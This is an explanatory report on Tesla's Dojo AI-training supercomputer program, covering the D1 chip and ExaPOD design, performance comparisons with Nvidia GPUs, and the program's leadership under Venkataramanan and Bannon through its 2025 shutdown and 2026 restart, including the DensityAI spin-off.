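# Who led Tesla's Dojo supercomputer program, from its launch to its 2025 shutdown and 2026 restart

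## What Dojo was and who was in charge of it

Dojo is Tesla's program to design its own chips and build supercomputers from them to train the neural networks behind its driver-assistance software and its humanoid robot, Optimus. The supercomputers are also called Dojo. Ganesh Venkataramanan, a chip designer formerly at AMD, ran the program until November 2023. Peter Bannon, formerly at Apple, then ran it until August 2025, when Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, ordered it closed. Musk restarted it in January 2026.

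### Training, inference and the case for a Tesla computer

A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called parameters. To train the network, a computer runs examples through it, measures how wrong the outputs are, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over a very large amount of data. Using the finished network is called inference. In a Tesla, an onboard chip does the inference quickly and on little power, while training happens in a data center. Tesla designed the first Dojo machines for training.

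The two activities form a loop, which Shapiro described in *Tesla Unveils Top AV Training Supercomputer Powered by NVIDIA A100 GPUs*, an Nvidia blog post of June 2021. A network runs in the car in "shadow mode", making predictions without controlling anything, and the system logs its mistakes. Engineers collect the hard cases into a training set, train the network on them in the data center until it stops failing, and send it back to the cars. Tesla then had more than a million cars on the road, and the training set held about a million ten-second video clips, or 1.5 petabytes (1.5 million gigabytes). By the autumn of 2022, according to *Tesla AI Day 2022* (McLellan, 2022), training used 1.4 billion video frames and took 100,000 hours of GPU time, which is more than eleven years on a single GPU (the graphics chip on which most companies train their networks).

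Nvidia sells such chips, and Tesla bought thousands of them. When Tesla unveiled Dojo in August 2021, Venkataramanan explained why the company was building a different kind. In a transcript published by TweakTown, he said Musk had asked for "a super-fast training computer" a few years earlier, and he set a target of four times the performance at the same cost, 1.3 times the performance per watt and a fifth of the floor space. His technical argument concerned the wiring that processors in a large training computer use to exchange data. He said that adding processors is easy, but raising bandwidth (how much data moves per second) is very difficult, and cutting latency (how long each message takes) is harder still. A company starting afresh could design for bandwidth and latency first.

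Musk gave a more modest reason for Dojo in July 2023. Data Center Dynamics quoted him as saying of Nvidia that "if they could deliver us enough GPUs, we might not need Dojo". This makes Dojo look more like insurance against a GPU shortage. It is hard to reconcile with the 2021 claim that Dojo did four times the work for the money, because Tesla would then have wanted it however many GPUs Nvidia could ship.

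### From the D1 to the ExaPOD

The smallest unit of the hardware is the node, a complete small processor with its own memory. Venkataramanan said his engineers based its size on how far a signal could travel in one tick of a clock running at two billion ticks a second. The node mainly multiplies grids of numbers, in blocks of 8 by 8 by 4. Each block takes 256 multiplications, each with an addition, so a node that finishes a block on every tick does 512 operations per tick, or just over a trillion a second (about one teraflop).

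The D1, the first Dojo chip, has 354 of these nodes in a flat grid. Tesla designed it, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made it, with 50 billion transistors on 645 square millimeters of silicon. *The Microarchitecture of Tesla's Exa-Scale Computer*, a slide presentation by Talpes, Williams and Das Sarma for the 2022 Hot Chips engineering conference, gives its speed as 362 teraflops. Some sources give 376 teraflops, but *The Microarchitecture of DOJO, Tesla's Exa-Scale Computer*, a 2023 journal article by Tesla engineers Talpes, Sarma and colleagues, repeats the 362 figure, which also matches the total for 354 nodes at the rate worked out above.

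Twenty-five D1 chips, five by five, make a training tile, a single module that also contains the power supply and the cooling. It draws 15 kilowatts and delivers about 9 petaflops (25 × 362 = 9,050 teraflops). Six tiles sit in a tray, two trays in a cabinet, and ten cabinets make an ExaPOD, the full unit that Tesla planned to build. The sum then runs:

- 6 × 2 × 10 = 120 tiles
- 120 × 25 = 3,000 D1 chips
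- 3,000 × 362 teraflops = 1,086,000 teraflops, or about 1.1 exaflops

An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second. At 376 teraflops per chip, the total would be 1.13 exaflops, so the choice between the two per-chip figures makes little difference. Data Center Dynamics also reported 1.1 exaflops from the unveiling.

Tesla already had a cluster of 5,760 Nvidia A100 GPUs, which Andrej Karpathy, then its senior director of AI, showed in June 2021. Shapiro rated it at 1.8 exaflops. One ExaPOD would have had about 60 percent of that theoretical speed.

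Such a comparison is fair only if both figures use the same number format. A computer can store a number in 64, 32, 16 or 8 bits. Using fewer bits makes calculations faster but less precise, and training still works with a good deal of imprecision. The D1's 362 teraflops applies to BF16, a 16-bit format, and to CFP8, Tesla's own 8-bit format. Shapiro named no format for the 1.8 exaflops, but the figure works out to 312 teraflops per GPU, which matches two Nvidia ratings for the A100. One is for TF32, a format more precise than BF16, and assumes that the chip skips multiplications by zero. Nvidia used that rating for a cluster Meta built from 6,080 A100s, which it put at 1,895 petaflops. The other rating is for ordinary 16-bit work without that shortcut. The two machines can therefore be compared in 16-bit arithmetic, where the GPU cluster had 1.8 exaflops against 1.1 for an ExaPOD, and a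 D1 was about 16 percent faster than an A100. These are peak speeds, and they don't show how much of the peak a real training run would reach.

The word "exaflop" needs care for the same reason. AIwire (2021) quoted an earlier promise that Dojo would deliver "a truly useful exaflop at de facto FP32", FP32 being the 32-bit format. A D1 chip reaches only 22 teraflops in FP32, so a whole ExaPOD would reach 0.066 exaflops, and a full exaflop would take about 45,000 chips. "De facto" may have meant that 16-bit results would be as good as 32-bit ones in practice, but if the promise is read literally, the ExaPOD fell short by a factor of fifteen.

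Nvidia's figures also drop on the standard supercomputer test, which uses 64-bit numbers. Houston, in *DGX A100 SuperPOD*, rated a machine with 2,240 A100s at more than one exaflop for AI work but 27.6 petaflops on that test. Data Center Dynamics accordingly put Tesla's GPU cluster at up to 80 petaflops, less than a twentieth of Shapiro's figure.

### Memory on the chip

The D1's memory set it apart. A GPU such as the A100 keeps the network's parameters and intermediate results in large memory chips beside the processor and fetches them as needed. Tesla gave each D1 node 1.25 megabytes of SRAM, a fast but bulky kind of memory that sits on the processor, and gave the chip no direct connection to outside memory. Each node can load 400 gigabytes a second from its SRAM, or about 142 terabytes a second across a chip.

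The links between chips had to make up for the small size of each store. Data moves from one node to the next in a single clock cycle. Each of the D1's four edges can carry two terabytes a second to the neighboring chip in the tile, with a delay of about 100 nanoseconds, or 900 gigabytes a second if the edge leads out of the tile. Talpes and colleagues put this at ten times the bandwidth of a typical distributed system.

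In *Super-Compute System Scaling for ML Training*, Chang, Kurian and colleagues described a system that holds only one copy of a network's parameters, split across the tiles. Just before computing a layer, the tiles copy its parameters to wherever they are needed. While they compute that layer, the next layer's parameters are already on their way, and the tiles discard the old copies when they finish. For one layer, every tile may hold all the layer's parameters and process its own share of the video. For the next, two tiles may each compute half the layer and add their partial results. On most hardware, the second arrangement is slow across chip boundaries because the chips wait for each other. Tesla's engineers intended Dojo's links to avoid this delay, so that a network could spread over many chips almost as if they were one.

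The drawback was limited memory capacity. A D1 holds 440 megabytes, while each A100 in Tesla's cluster had 80 gigabytes, about 180 times as much. BERT, a language model from 2018, has 340 million parameters, according to ALCF's *Inside the NVIDIA Ampere A100 GPU in ThetaGPU and Perlmutter* (2021). At two bytes each, they take up 680 megabytes, more than a D1 can hold even without training data. An entire ExaPOD had 1.3 terabytes of SRAM.

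Tesla therefore needed external memory, which it put at the edges of the grid on cards called Dojo Interface Processors. Each card holds 32 gigabytes, and the cards in a full ExaPOD hold 13 terabytes in total. But one card's memory supplies 800 gigabytes a second, a small fraction of what a single D1 reads from its own SRAM, so the machine ran well only while its work stayed on the chips. According to Byrne, in *Tesla Dojo Opens for AI Training*, Tesla at first could not move data fast enough to keep the D1s busy, and it made the cards, which required more custom silicon, partly to fix this. The cards may have been planned earlier than this account suggests, since Venkataramanan had already described interface processors with shared memory at the unveiling in 2021. Either way, the design required the extra chips and boards.

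Sending data over long distances within the grid was also difficult, because a message crossing all of it might need about 30 hops, each taking up links that other messages could have used. Tesla added an Ethernet network as a shortcut, which cut the trip to about four hops at much lower bandwidth, and its engineers advised programmers to keep most traffic local. Video caused another problem, which any training computer would have faced. Compressed video stores few complete pictures, so extracting one frame from the middle of a clip requires decoding many others first. ServeTheHome's *Tesla Dojo Custom AI Supercomputer at HC34* reports that one of three Tesla neural networks needed more of this preparation than a single host computer could supply, so Tesla spread the work over several.

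SemiAnalysis' *The Tesla Dojo Chip Is Impressive* raised two objections: researchers would have to trim and tune their models to fit the SRAM, on a system meant to free them from such limits, and 3,000 chips were far too few to spread the development cost over. The cost objection seems harder to answer. Tesla was writing a compiler to hide some of the tuning. But according to McLellan, Tesla announced seven ExaPODs for Palo Alto in 2022, and even those would have used only 21,000 chips, while Nvidia spreads its design costs over all its customers.

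### The chain of command

Dojo grew out of a group that Tesla had set up to develop the inference chip inside its cars. Jim Keller, who had designed successful processors at AMD and Apple, joined Tesla in 2016 and took charge of its in-house AI chip. He left in April 2018. Meyer (2018) reported in *Tesla’s Autopilot Ambitions Just Took Another Big Hit* that Bannon, another veteran of Apple's chip team, took over the hardware for Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and Karpathy took over all of its software.

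Venkataramanan was involved from the beginning. Electrek's *Tesla’s head of Dojo supercomputer is out, possibly over issues with next-gen* (2023) reports that "Jim Keller and company" hired him after he had spent 14 years at AMD. Ludlow and Gurman's Bloomberg report, *Tesla’s push into supercomputers, potentially worth $500 billion in added market value* (2023), credited him with setting up Tesla's AI hardware and silicon teams in 2016. Both can be true if Keller had overall charge and Venkataramanan built the teams under him. Drive Tesla Canada's *Peter Bannon takes over Project Dojo as Ganesh Venkataramanan leaves Tesla* summarized his LinkedIn profile as showing nearly three years as director of Autopilot hardware and then more than five as senior director.

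It is less certain when he began leading Dojo. Ludlow and Gurman's anonymous sources said in December 2023 that he had led it for five years, which suggests he started in late 2018, some months before Musk first mentioned the project publicly.

Formally, Venkataramanan ran Dojo within the field that Bannon had taken over in 2018, but no available source shows that he reported to Bannon. In August 2020, Shahan (2020), in *Tesla Autopilot Innovation Comes From Team Of ~300 Jedi Engineers*, listed the engineering leads who reported directly to Musk. The list included Bannon, for "chip/computer & low voltage systems", but not Venkataramanan. This makes it more likely that Venkataramanan reported through Bannon, though Shahan did not present the list as complete. Venkataramanan's rank of senior director does not rule out his reporting directly to Musk, because some of Musk's 28 direct reports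 at Tesla in October 2022 were directors and even senior managers, according to The Information. Musk also met the senior Autopilot managers every week, according to a separate article in The Information, so Venkataramanan may have dealt with him directly even if he formally reported to someone else.

Bannon had worked on Dojo before he took it over. Ludlow and Gurman named him and Venkataramanan among the designers of the D1 chip, and Bannon and Venkataramanan also co-wrote the 2023 journal article on it. Bannon's title was vice president of Low Voltage and Silicon Engineering, according to The Org's *Pete Bannon*.

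Since the restart, Tesla has included Dojo 3 in the chip roadmap it published in November 2026, which Tom's Hardware covered in *Tesla unveils AI accelerator roadmap*. The program has also lost another senior engineer, Shishuang Sun, who moved in July 2026 to DensityAI, a company founded by former Dojo staff, according to DIGITIMES's *Tesla senior chip engineer joins DensityAI as in-house plans face more strain* (2026). *Tesla loses another top chip engineer to ex-Dojo startup DensityAI* (Lambert, 2026) describes Sun as a senior hardware director on Dojo and Autopilot.

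| Who led Dojo | From and to | Job title at Tesla | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ganesh Venkataramanan | About late 2018 to November 2023 | Senior director, Autopilot hardware | Ludlow and Gurman; Electrek |
| Peter Bannon | November 2023 to August 2025 | Vice president, Low Voltage and Silicon Engineering | Ludlow and Gurman; The Org |
| Elon Musk | After August 2025: closed, then restarted in January 2026 | Chief executive | Tom's Hardware, for Dojo 3 on the roadmap |

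## Ganesh Venkataramanan: building Dojo, leaving Tesla and founding DensityAI

Venkataramanan designed processors at AMD before he joined Tesla in 2016. Electrek gives his time at AMD as 14 years, and RAISE Summit, an AI conference that listed him as a speaker under the name Ganesh Venkat, gives it as 15. According to the conference's biography, he studied engineering at the University of Bombay and integrated electronics at IIT Delhi, and he holds about 30 patents. At AMD he worked on the Opteron, the first chip to extend the x86 instruction set of ordinary PCs from 32 bits to 64. He also worked on the first dual-core x86 processors and on two later designs, Zen and K12. Keller oversaw Zen and K12 before he moved to Tesla, which probably explains why he hired Venkataramanan there.

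The biography also credits Venkataramanan with starting Tesla's AI hardware group, delivering the computer that runs driver-assistance software in millions of its cars, and conceiving Dojo. Speakers usually supply these biographies themselves. Bloomberg's reporting supports the claim that he started the group. Electrek wrote only that he took part in developing the car computer's chips. The biography is the only source for the claim that he conceived Dojo.

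Venkataramanan's team included well-known designers such as Emil Talpes and Debjit Das Sarma, who presented the D1 at Hot Chips. Bill Chang worked on everything around the chip. South Park Commons, an investor in Chang's later company, lists his role at Tesla as chief system engineer of the Dojo supercomputer on its web page *Density AI*.

### What Tesla showed and what it ran

Tesla unveiled the D1 and the first training tile on August 19, 2021, at AI Day, an event it held largely to recruit engineers. Venkataramanan gave the Dojo presentation and held up a tile on stage. He said his engineers had got their first working tile only the week before and had run it on a laboratory bench with limited cooling. It had run a small language model that Karpathy had written. The tile had 25 chips, while the planned ExaPOD would have 3,000, and Tesla had yet to assemble a cabinet. Venkataramanan said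 his team was also planning a next generation and hoped for a tenfold improvement.

By the second AI Day, on September 30, 2022, Tesla had its first cabinet. Chang told the audience that in a test of the power and cooling equipment earlier that year, Tesla pushed the load past two megawatts, tripped its electrical substation and got a call from the city. At 15 kilowatts a tile, a cabinet's tiles draw 180 kilowatts, so two megawatts would power the tiles of eleven cabinets, far more than Tesla had. Tesla was testing the building's supply, almost certainly with a substitute load, so the test is weak evidence of how much computing Dojo could do, though it is sometimes cited as proof of Dojo's power.

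At the same event, Tesla said it expected to finish the first ExaPOD in the first quarter of 2023, but it did not announce the start of Dojo production until July. Electrek reported that the first Dojo cluster came online that summer "after a significant delay". In December, Ludlow and Gurman reported that Tesla had installed Dojo hardware at a central site in Palo Alto in recent weeks, after previously spreading it over several data centers.

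So Tesla had Dojo machines running by the time Venkataramanan left, about two years after he first showed a tile. Neither report gives the number of chips or the share of Tesla's training that ran on them, so it is impossible to tell whether the company had completed even one ExaPOD. Expectations far exceeded what Tesla had built. Morgan Stanley estimated in 2023 that Dojo could add $500 billion to Tesla's market value.

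### The departure in November 2023

Ludlow and Gurman broke the news on December 7, 2023, the month after Venkataramanan left. They relied on anonymous sources, one of whom said that Venkataramanan no longer appeared in Tesla's internal directories. At least one other member of the group had also left. The reporters could not learn why, and neither Musk nor Tesla immediately responded.

In November, a single unnamed source had told Electrek that Tesla had let Venkataramanan go, and that rumors inside the company linked this to Dojo 2, the second-generation chip, which was not meeting expectations. Electrek could not confirm any of this and published the story only after Bloomberg reported his departure. It added that others had also been let go.

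The two accounts are compatible, since a colleague who "left" may have resigned or been dismissed. Electrek argued that Bloomberg's report gave Electrek's source some credibility. That is partly fair, because the source knew of the departure weeks before the public did and so probably had some access to the company. But someone can easily know that a senior manager has gone without knowing why. The source's claim about Dojo 2 is weaker still, because the source passed it on as office rumor.

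The circumstances don't settle whether Tesla fired Venkataramanan either. It might well have done so because the first cluster was late. But Tesla was installing the machines in Palo Alto at about the time he left, and it replaced him without abandoning the project. It dropped Dojo 2 in August 2025, but that was 21 months later and under a different leader, so it is poor evidence of what Musk thought of the chip in November 2023. Venkataramanan's departure that month is well supported, but his dismissal is an unconfirmed claim from one person, who also repeated a rumor about the reason.

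### DensityAI

DensityAI, a company that designs AI chips, became publicly known on August 6, 2025, when Bloomberg Law's *Former Tesla Executives Create Data Center Firm DensityAI* (2025) named Venkataramanan as a founder along with Chang and Ben Floering, both also formerly of Tesla. The company was still operating without publicity and was in talks to raise hundreds of millions of dollars. This timing gives little support to the common account that Venkataramanan left Tesla in 2023 to found DensityAI.

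It is unclear when DensityAI was founded. One version of the South Park Commons page lists 2024 beside the company's name, which could be the year it was founded or the year it joined the investor's program. The Information's *Startup Founded by ex-Tesla Dojo Leaders Nears $10 Billion Valuation*, from September 2026, described DensityAI as "founded just a year ago", which suggests 2025, though the year may be counted from the company's first publicity.

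The sources differ on who founded DensityAI. The version of the investor's page that describes Chang's role at Tesla names only Chang and Floering as founders, with Chang as chief executive. RAISE Summit lists Venkataramanan as chief executive and co-founder, and Lambert gives Chang's position as chief technology officer. Perhaps Chang and Floering started the company and Venkataramanan joined a little later and took over, or perhaps the page was incomplete. None of these sources dates the company's beginnings before 2024 or shows that Venkataramanan had it in mind when he left Tesla.

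About 20 former members of the Dojo team, some of them senior, had joined DensityAI by August 2025, according to the Indian broadcaster NDTV. Martin Viecha, who used to run Tesla's investor relations, became an adviser. Lambert wrote that the 20 followed Venkataramanan "out the door", though Venkataramanan had left Tesla well over a year before the company became publicly known.

DensityAI first presented itself as a supplier of chips, hardware and software for AI data centers, with customers in the car industry, robotics and other industrial fields. Lambert called this effectively the mission that Tesla had given up. The South Park Commons page that mentions 2024 instead describes chips for inference with the largest language models, especially on long texts. Tesla had built Dojo for training, mostly on video.

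The new chips depend on what the investor calls a novel memory architecture, which addresses the problem that limited the D1. A language model produces text in small pieces, and for each piece the hardware reads most or all of the model's parameters from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters, at one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes. An A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory can hold it, but reads that memory at about two terabytes a second, which limits it to about 29 pieces of text a second for a single user. A D1 reads its own SRAM about 70 times faster, but storing the model would take 160 D1s.

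DensityAI wants to combine the speed of SRAM with the capacity of HBM, the stacked memory that modern GPUs use. South Park Commons, which has a financial interest in DensityAI as an investor, claims that this combination is faster and uses less energy than GPUs on large models with long inputs, but it gives no measurements.

DensityAI is hiring people to build complete machines. In an undated job advertisement, *DensityAI's Electrical Engineer, Hardware Systems*, the company sought an engineer to design circuit boards and power supplies for its accelerator chips and get them working in the laboratory. The job is open only to "U.S. persons" because it involves information controlled under U.S. arms-export rules. That hints at defense work, though the advertisement mentions no defense customer.

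Shishuang Sun joined DensityAI in July 2026, bringing more of the same expertise. Sun had first worked at Tesla in Keller's time, then spent just over two years at Waymo, the self-driving car company, and returned in January 2021 as a principal engineer for Dojo and Autopilot. Tesla promoted him to senior director of AI hardware design in April 2025. According to Lambert, his work covered chip packaging, power delivery, circuit boards and cooling. This work turns a finished chip design into a working machine, and it was also what made the Dojo tile unusual. At DensityAI he lists his role as packaging and system hardware.

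By September 2026, DensityAI was in advanced talks to raise hundreds of millions of dollars at a valuation of $10 billion, according to two unnamed people cited by The Information. 格隆汇's *AI芯片初创企业DensityAI正进入融资谈判后期 投后估值接近100亿美元* (2026), an item from a Chinese financial news service, also cites unnamed people, who said the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz was in talks to lead the round. They also said DensityAI's managers had told potential investors that Amazon Web Services had agreed to buy the company's chips if they met performance targets.

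If that agreement exists as described, it does not commit Amazon to anything until the chips perform, but it suggests that a large customer took the design seriously enough to name its terms. No report that the funding round had closed appears to have surfaced by early December 2026, so the $10 billion price is still under negotiation.

### The company Tesla bought in 2026

During the same year, some observers came to suspect that Tesla had bought DensityAI. The suspicion began with one sentence in Tesla's financial filing for the first quarter of 2026, quoted in full in Electrek's *Tesla (TSLA) quietly discloses $2 billion AI hardware company acquisition buried in*. Tesla had agreed in April to buy an unnamed AI hardware company for up to $2 billion in Tesla stock and equity awards. About $1.8 billion of this was subject to conditions on continued service, which normally means that staff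 must stay, and on the successful deployment of the company's technology.

Tesla completed the purchase in the second quarter and gave final figures in its next filing, as Electrek's *Tesla quietly closes its secret ~$2 billion AI hardware deal* reported:

| | April agreement | Completed purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum price | $2.00 billion | $1.95 billion |
| Part subject to conditions | About $1.8 billion | $1.73 billion |
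| Remainder | About $200 million | $222 million, for a patent and related technology |

Tesla recorded no expense for the performance-based awards because it judged that meeting the conditions was "improbable". Under American accounting rules, a company starts to record the cost of such awards only when it considers the targets likely to be met, and a newly bought, undeployed technology could easily fail that test. Electrek took the word as close to an admission that the purchase might fail, but it may mean less than that.

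The identification with DensityAI seems to have started with Fred Lambert, Electrek's editor in chief. Basenor's *Tesla's $2B AI Hardware Acquisition*, a blog post from a seller of Tesla accessories, traces it to his post on X in April. So when Electrek wrote in July that "market speculation" centered on DensityAI, it was partly describing its own editor's guess. Gizmodo's *Tesla Reveals Mysterious $2 Billion AI Hardware Deal in SEC Filing* credited Electrek with finding the sentence and called the company a mystery.

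It was a reasonable guess in April, because Musk had restarted Dojo in January and DensityAI had many of the people who had built the first version. Such conditions suit technology that is promising but unproven, as DensityAI's was. A payment that depends on staff staying would also make sense for Tesla, which had already lost those engineers once.

Later events fit this guess badly. Tesla had completed the purchase by the end of June, yet Sun left Tesla for DensityAI in July, and Lambert himself reported this as Tesla losing an engineer to a competitor. On July 9, DensityAI advertised for a lawyer (*Legal Counsel*, 2026) who would report to its own general counsel, handle its own contracts with chip factories, help build a legal team and receive equity under its own guidelines. Neither fact rules out the guess, because a subsidiary can keep its name and its lawyers for a while after a takeover.

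The funding talks are much stronger evidence that Tesla didn't buy DensityAI. Outside investors would hardly negotiate in September to buy shares in DensityAI at a $10 billion valuation if Tesla had bought the whole company three months earlier for a fifth of that. Tesla accounted for its deal as a purchase of assets, but it described what it had acquired as a company, and taking only some of DensityAI's technology wouldn't fit that description. The reports of the talks rely on anonymous sources, but they would have to be badly wrong for Tesla to have bought DensityAI.

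DensityAI was therefore very probably not the company that Tesla bought. Tesla did not name the seller in either filing, and the seller does not appear to have been identified since.

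## Peter Bannon: taking over Dojo and the shutdown of August 2025

Peter Bannon had been designing processors for nearly 40 years when he took over Dojo in November 2023. He graduated from the University of Massachusetts at Amherst in 1984 and joined Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). Intel (2003) described him as lead architect of several Alpha chips, DEC's 64-bit server processors, when it made him an Intel Fellow, a rank held by 46 of its engineers. Compaq, which had acquired DEC, had agreed in 2001 to move all its 64-bit servers, including those that used Alpha, to Intel's Itanium processors. Bannon was among more than 300 engineers who went to Intel under that agreement, and he became director of Itanium development.

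He next became a vice president at PA Semi, a small chip company that Apple bought in 2008. During his eight years at Apple, the company released its A4 to A9 chips. In Tesla's *TSLA Q2 2018 Earnings Call* (2018), Bannon told investors that he had led the design of the iPhone 5's processor (the A6) and built the team behind the iPhone 5S's processor (the A7). He called the A7 the world's first 64-bit processor to use ARM, the instruction set that nearly all phones use. 9to5Mac's *Tesla hires yet another chip architecture titan out of Apple’s PA Semi* also credits him and Keller with leading work on the A4.

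Bannon followed Keller to Tesla in 2016 and designed the part of the in-car computer that runs neural networks. His team first surveyed what other companies offered and found, he said, that most had added something to an existing processor or GPU to speed up neural networks. Tesla started from scratch because it knew what its own networks looked like and could project how they would grow. By August 2018 the chips were working in test cars. Musk said they could process more than 2,000 video frames a second, against 200 for the Nvidia hardware they would replace, at the same cost.

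Nvidia objected to Tesla's comparisons when Tesla unveiled the chip in April 2019. MIT Technology Review noted that Tesla's computer, which used two of the chips, had less than half the processing power of Nvidia's equivalent. Musk's figure could still be right, because he was comparing the chip with the older Nvidia hardware already in Tesla's cars. Tesla put the chip into production, and its successors include AI5 and AI6, the designs Musk favored when he gave up Dojo in 2025.

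CNBC's *Tesla exec leading development of chip tech and Dojo supercomputer is leaving* gives Bannon's final title as vice president of hardware design engineering, reporting directly to Musk. His title on The Org, which mentions low voltage and silicon engineering, may be an earlier one. TTNews' *Tesla’s Dojo Supercomputer Head Exits in Blow to Efforts*, a reprint of Ludlow and Gurman's 2023 report, calls him a "director at Tesla for the past seven years". This has caused some confusion, but "director" was a staff rank, not a seat on the board. Tesla introduced him on the August 2018 call as director of silicon engineering, and Tesla (2018) listed him on the following quarter's call as director of hardware engineering.

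### Dojo under Bannon

When Bannon took over, Tesla was installing Dojo machines in Palo Alto, and Musk had said the company would invest more than $1 billion in the project by the end of 2024. But Tesla was also buying Nvidia GPUs on a much larger scale. Its main cluster had 5,760 A100s in 2021. In April 2024, Tesla told investors that it had about 35,000 H100s, the A100's successor, running and expected to have about 85,000 by December (Tesla, 2024).

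An H100 has a peak speed of about 989 teraflops in 16-bit arithmetic, 2.7 times that of a D1. A complete ExaPOD, at 1,086,000 teraflops, therefore had the peak speed of about 1,100 H100s. Tesla would have needed 32 ExaPODs to match the GPUs it was already running in April 2024, and it had announced seven. Nvidia started selling the H100 in 2022, so the D1 had lost its small lead on paper before the first Dojo cluster came online.

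The number of D1 chips Tesla installed under Bannon is unknown. According to BusinessGhana's *Elon Musk confirms shutdown of Tesla Dojo an evolutionary dead end*, the first Dojo supercomputer ran on a mix of D1 chips and Nvidia GPUs, so even a reliable figure for its total computing power wouldn't show how much came from Tesla's own chips. Bellan (2025), in *Tesla shuts down Dojo, the AI training supercomputer*, reports that in August 2024 Musk stopped talking publicly about Dojo and began promoting Cortex, a cluster of Nvidia GPUs at Tesla's Texas headquarters.

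Tesla planned a second cluster, Dojo 2, built from a second-generation chip, the D2, but it does not appear to have published the chip's specifications or tape-out date. The best indication of the cluster's planned size is Musk's forecast to investors on July 23, 2025, that it would be operating at scale in 2026, with the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s. Reaching that with the old hardware would have taken 91 ExaPODs, or about 273,000 D1 chips, so Tesla was counting on a far faster chip, a far larger installation or both. Musk closed the program about two weeks after the forecast.

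### August 6 to 10, 2025

On Wednesday, August 6, Bloomberg Law broke the news of DensityAI. The next day Bloomberg reported that Musk had ordered Dojo shut down and that Bannon was leaving. The fullest account is Bloomberg News' *Tesla Disbands Dojo Team in Blow to AI Autonomous Effort*, which relies on sources who asked for anonymity to discuss internal matters. Neither Tesla nor Bannon responded to Bloomberg's questions.

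CNBC then confirmed Bannon's departure but did not explain how it had done so. It cited Bloomberg for the shutdown order, so that claim still depended on Bloomberg's unnamed sources.

Late on Thursday night, Musk replied to a user on X that Tesla should not split its resources between "two quite different AI chip designs". He said that AI5, AI6 and later chips would be "excellent for inference and at least pretty good for training", and that Tesla was putting all its effort into them. In a second post, quoted in Grabien's *Doesn't Make Sense*, he proposed putting many AI5 or AI6 chips on one board to simplify the cabling between them. He added that "one could call that Dojo 3, I suppose".

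Musk did not say outright in either post that he had closed Dojo. He confirmed it on Sunday, August 10, writing, "I had to shut down Dojo and make some tough personnel choices". He explained that "all paths converged to AI6", which had made Dojo 2 "an evolutionary dead end".

| Bloomberg's unnamed sources | Musk's three posts |
|---|---|
| Musk ordered Dojo shut down | Confirmed on August 10 |
| Bannon was leaving (CNBC confirmed this) | "Tough personnel choices", with no names |
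| About 20 people had recently left for DensityAI | Not mentioned |
| Tesla was moving the remaining staff to other computing projects | Not mentioned |
| Tesla would rely more on Nvidia and AMD for computing power | Not mentioned |

It is still unclear whether Bannon resigned or Musk dismissed him. Electrek's *Elon Musk confirms he killed Tesla Dojo, but his reason raises eyebrows* (2025) raised the question at the time, and nobody involved seems to have answered it publicly. Bloomberg reported his exit together with the departures for DensityAI, but did not report that he went there too. Lambert, writing about DensityAI's former Tesla staff a year later, named Venkataramanan, Chang and Sun but not Bannon. No report of a new job for Bannon appears to have been published by early December 2026.

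### Musk's reasons and the loss of staff

Musk's most convincing argument is about cost, and it matches SemiAnalysis' objection to the D1. Tesla could spread the cost of designing AI5 and AI6 over its cars and robots, while a Dojo chip would go only into Tesla's data centers.

Electrek doubted that a chip designed for cars could also train networks well, because training generally needs high numerical precision while inference needs quick responses and low power consumption. Precision matters because training makes many tiny adjustments to a network's parameters. In BF16, for example, the next number above 1 is about 1.008, so adding 0.001 to a parameter of 1 gives a result that rounds back to 1. After a thousand such adjustments the parameter should have doubled, but it would still be 1. Training systems commonly avoid this by keeping a more precise copy of the parameters, often in 32 bits.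 A chip that only does inference never adjusts the parameters, so it can use 8 bits or fewer.

Training also requires fast links between chips, which were the main idea behind Dojo but which a car hardly needs. Musk's proposal to put many chips on one board would help, because short connections on a board are simpler and cheaper than cables between machines. His modest claim that the chips would be "at least pretty good" may turn out to be true, but no factory had yet made them when he said this in August 2025. According to Lambert, AI5 did not reach tape-out until April 2026, nearly two years behind Musk's original schedule, and Tesla did not expect volume production before mid-2027.

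Dojo 2 could have been an "evolutionary dead end" without being a bad chip. If the next Dojo was going to consist of AI6 chips, Dojo 2 would have no successor, and Tesla would have to adapt its training software to a different design soon after getting Dojo 2 to work. That is a sensible reason to cancel it, though it is less clear why Musk discovered this only in August.

Electrek attributed the shutdown to the engineers' departures, which it called "basically a mutiny", and dismissed Musk's account as a "fake narrative". The headline of TechRadar's *A new AI push?* likewise blamed the whole team leaving, although Bloomberg had reported that Tesla was reassigning the people who remained. The Decoder's *Tesla has shut down its Dojo supercomputer project* instead attributed the departures to the change of strategy. Bloomberg's sources said only that about 20 people had left recently. They did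 not claim that this caused the shutdown or give the size of the team, so it's hard to know how serious the losses were.

Electrek went too far in calling Musk's account fake. On the July 23 call, two weeks before the news broke, Musk said that he wanted Dojo 3 and AI6 to become "basically the same chip", so he can't have invented the idea in August to cover up a walkout. But the plan to merge the later chips does not by itself explain why he cancelled Dojo 2 so soon afterwards, because on the same call he still expected a large Dojo 2 cluster in 2026.

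The loss of 20 engineers would help to explain the shutdown. Electrek's other argument, that Musk would hardly have dismissed Bannon just after he delivered AI6, is weak because AI6 was still years from production. Stronger evidence comes from a January 2026 post, quoted by TechNews, in which Musk said Tesla would restart work on Dojo 3 now that the design of AI5 was "in good shape". That suggests Tesla had been short of engineers to work on both, which fits his complaint about divided resources as well as the departures. Most likely the plan for a single chip family had made Dojo 2 dispensable, and the departures made it difficult to finish.

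Delays may have contributed to the shutdown, but there is little evidence about them from Bannon's time. The first cluster was already late before he took over, and the claim that Dojo 2 was falling short of expectations comes from the 2023 office rumor. A cluster planned for 2026 would certainly have had to compete with Nvidia chips newer than the H100.

### What took Dojo's place

For training, Tesla relied on the GPUs it was already buying. Bloomberg's sources named Nvidia and AMD as suppliers of computing power but gave no quantities or prices. Tesla already had tens of thousands of Nvidia GPUs running, so shutting down Dojo mainly meant that it stopped developing an alternative to them. The decision left Tesla dependent on outside suppliers for training until AI5 or AI6 became available in large numbers.

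In July 2025 Tesla agreed to a $16.5 billion contract with Samsung that runs through 2033, an average of about $2 billion a year. Under the contract, Samsung will manufacture the AI6 chip at a new plant in Texas, which gives Tesla a second major chipmaker besides TSMC. Musk wrote that the plant would be dedicated to AI6 and that Samsung had agreed to let Tesla help make production more efficient.

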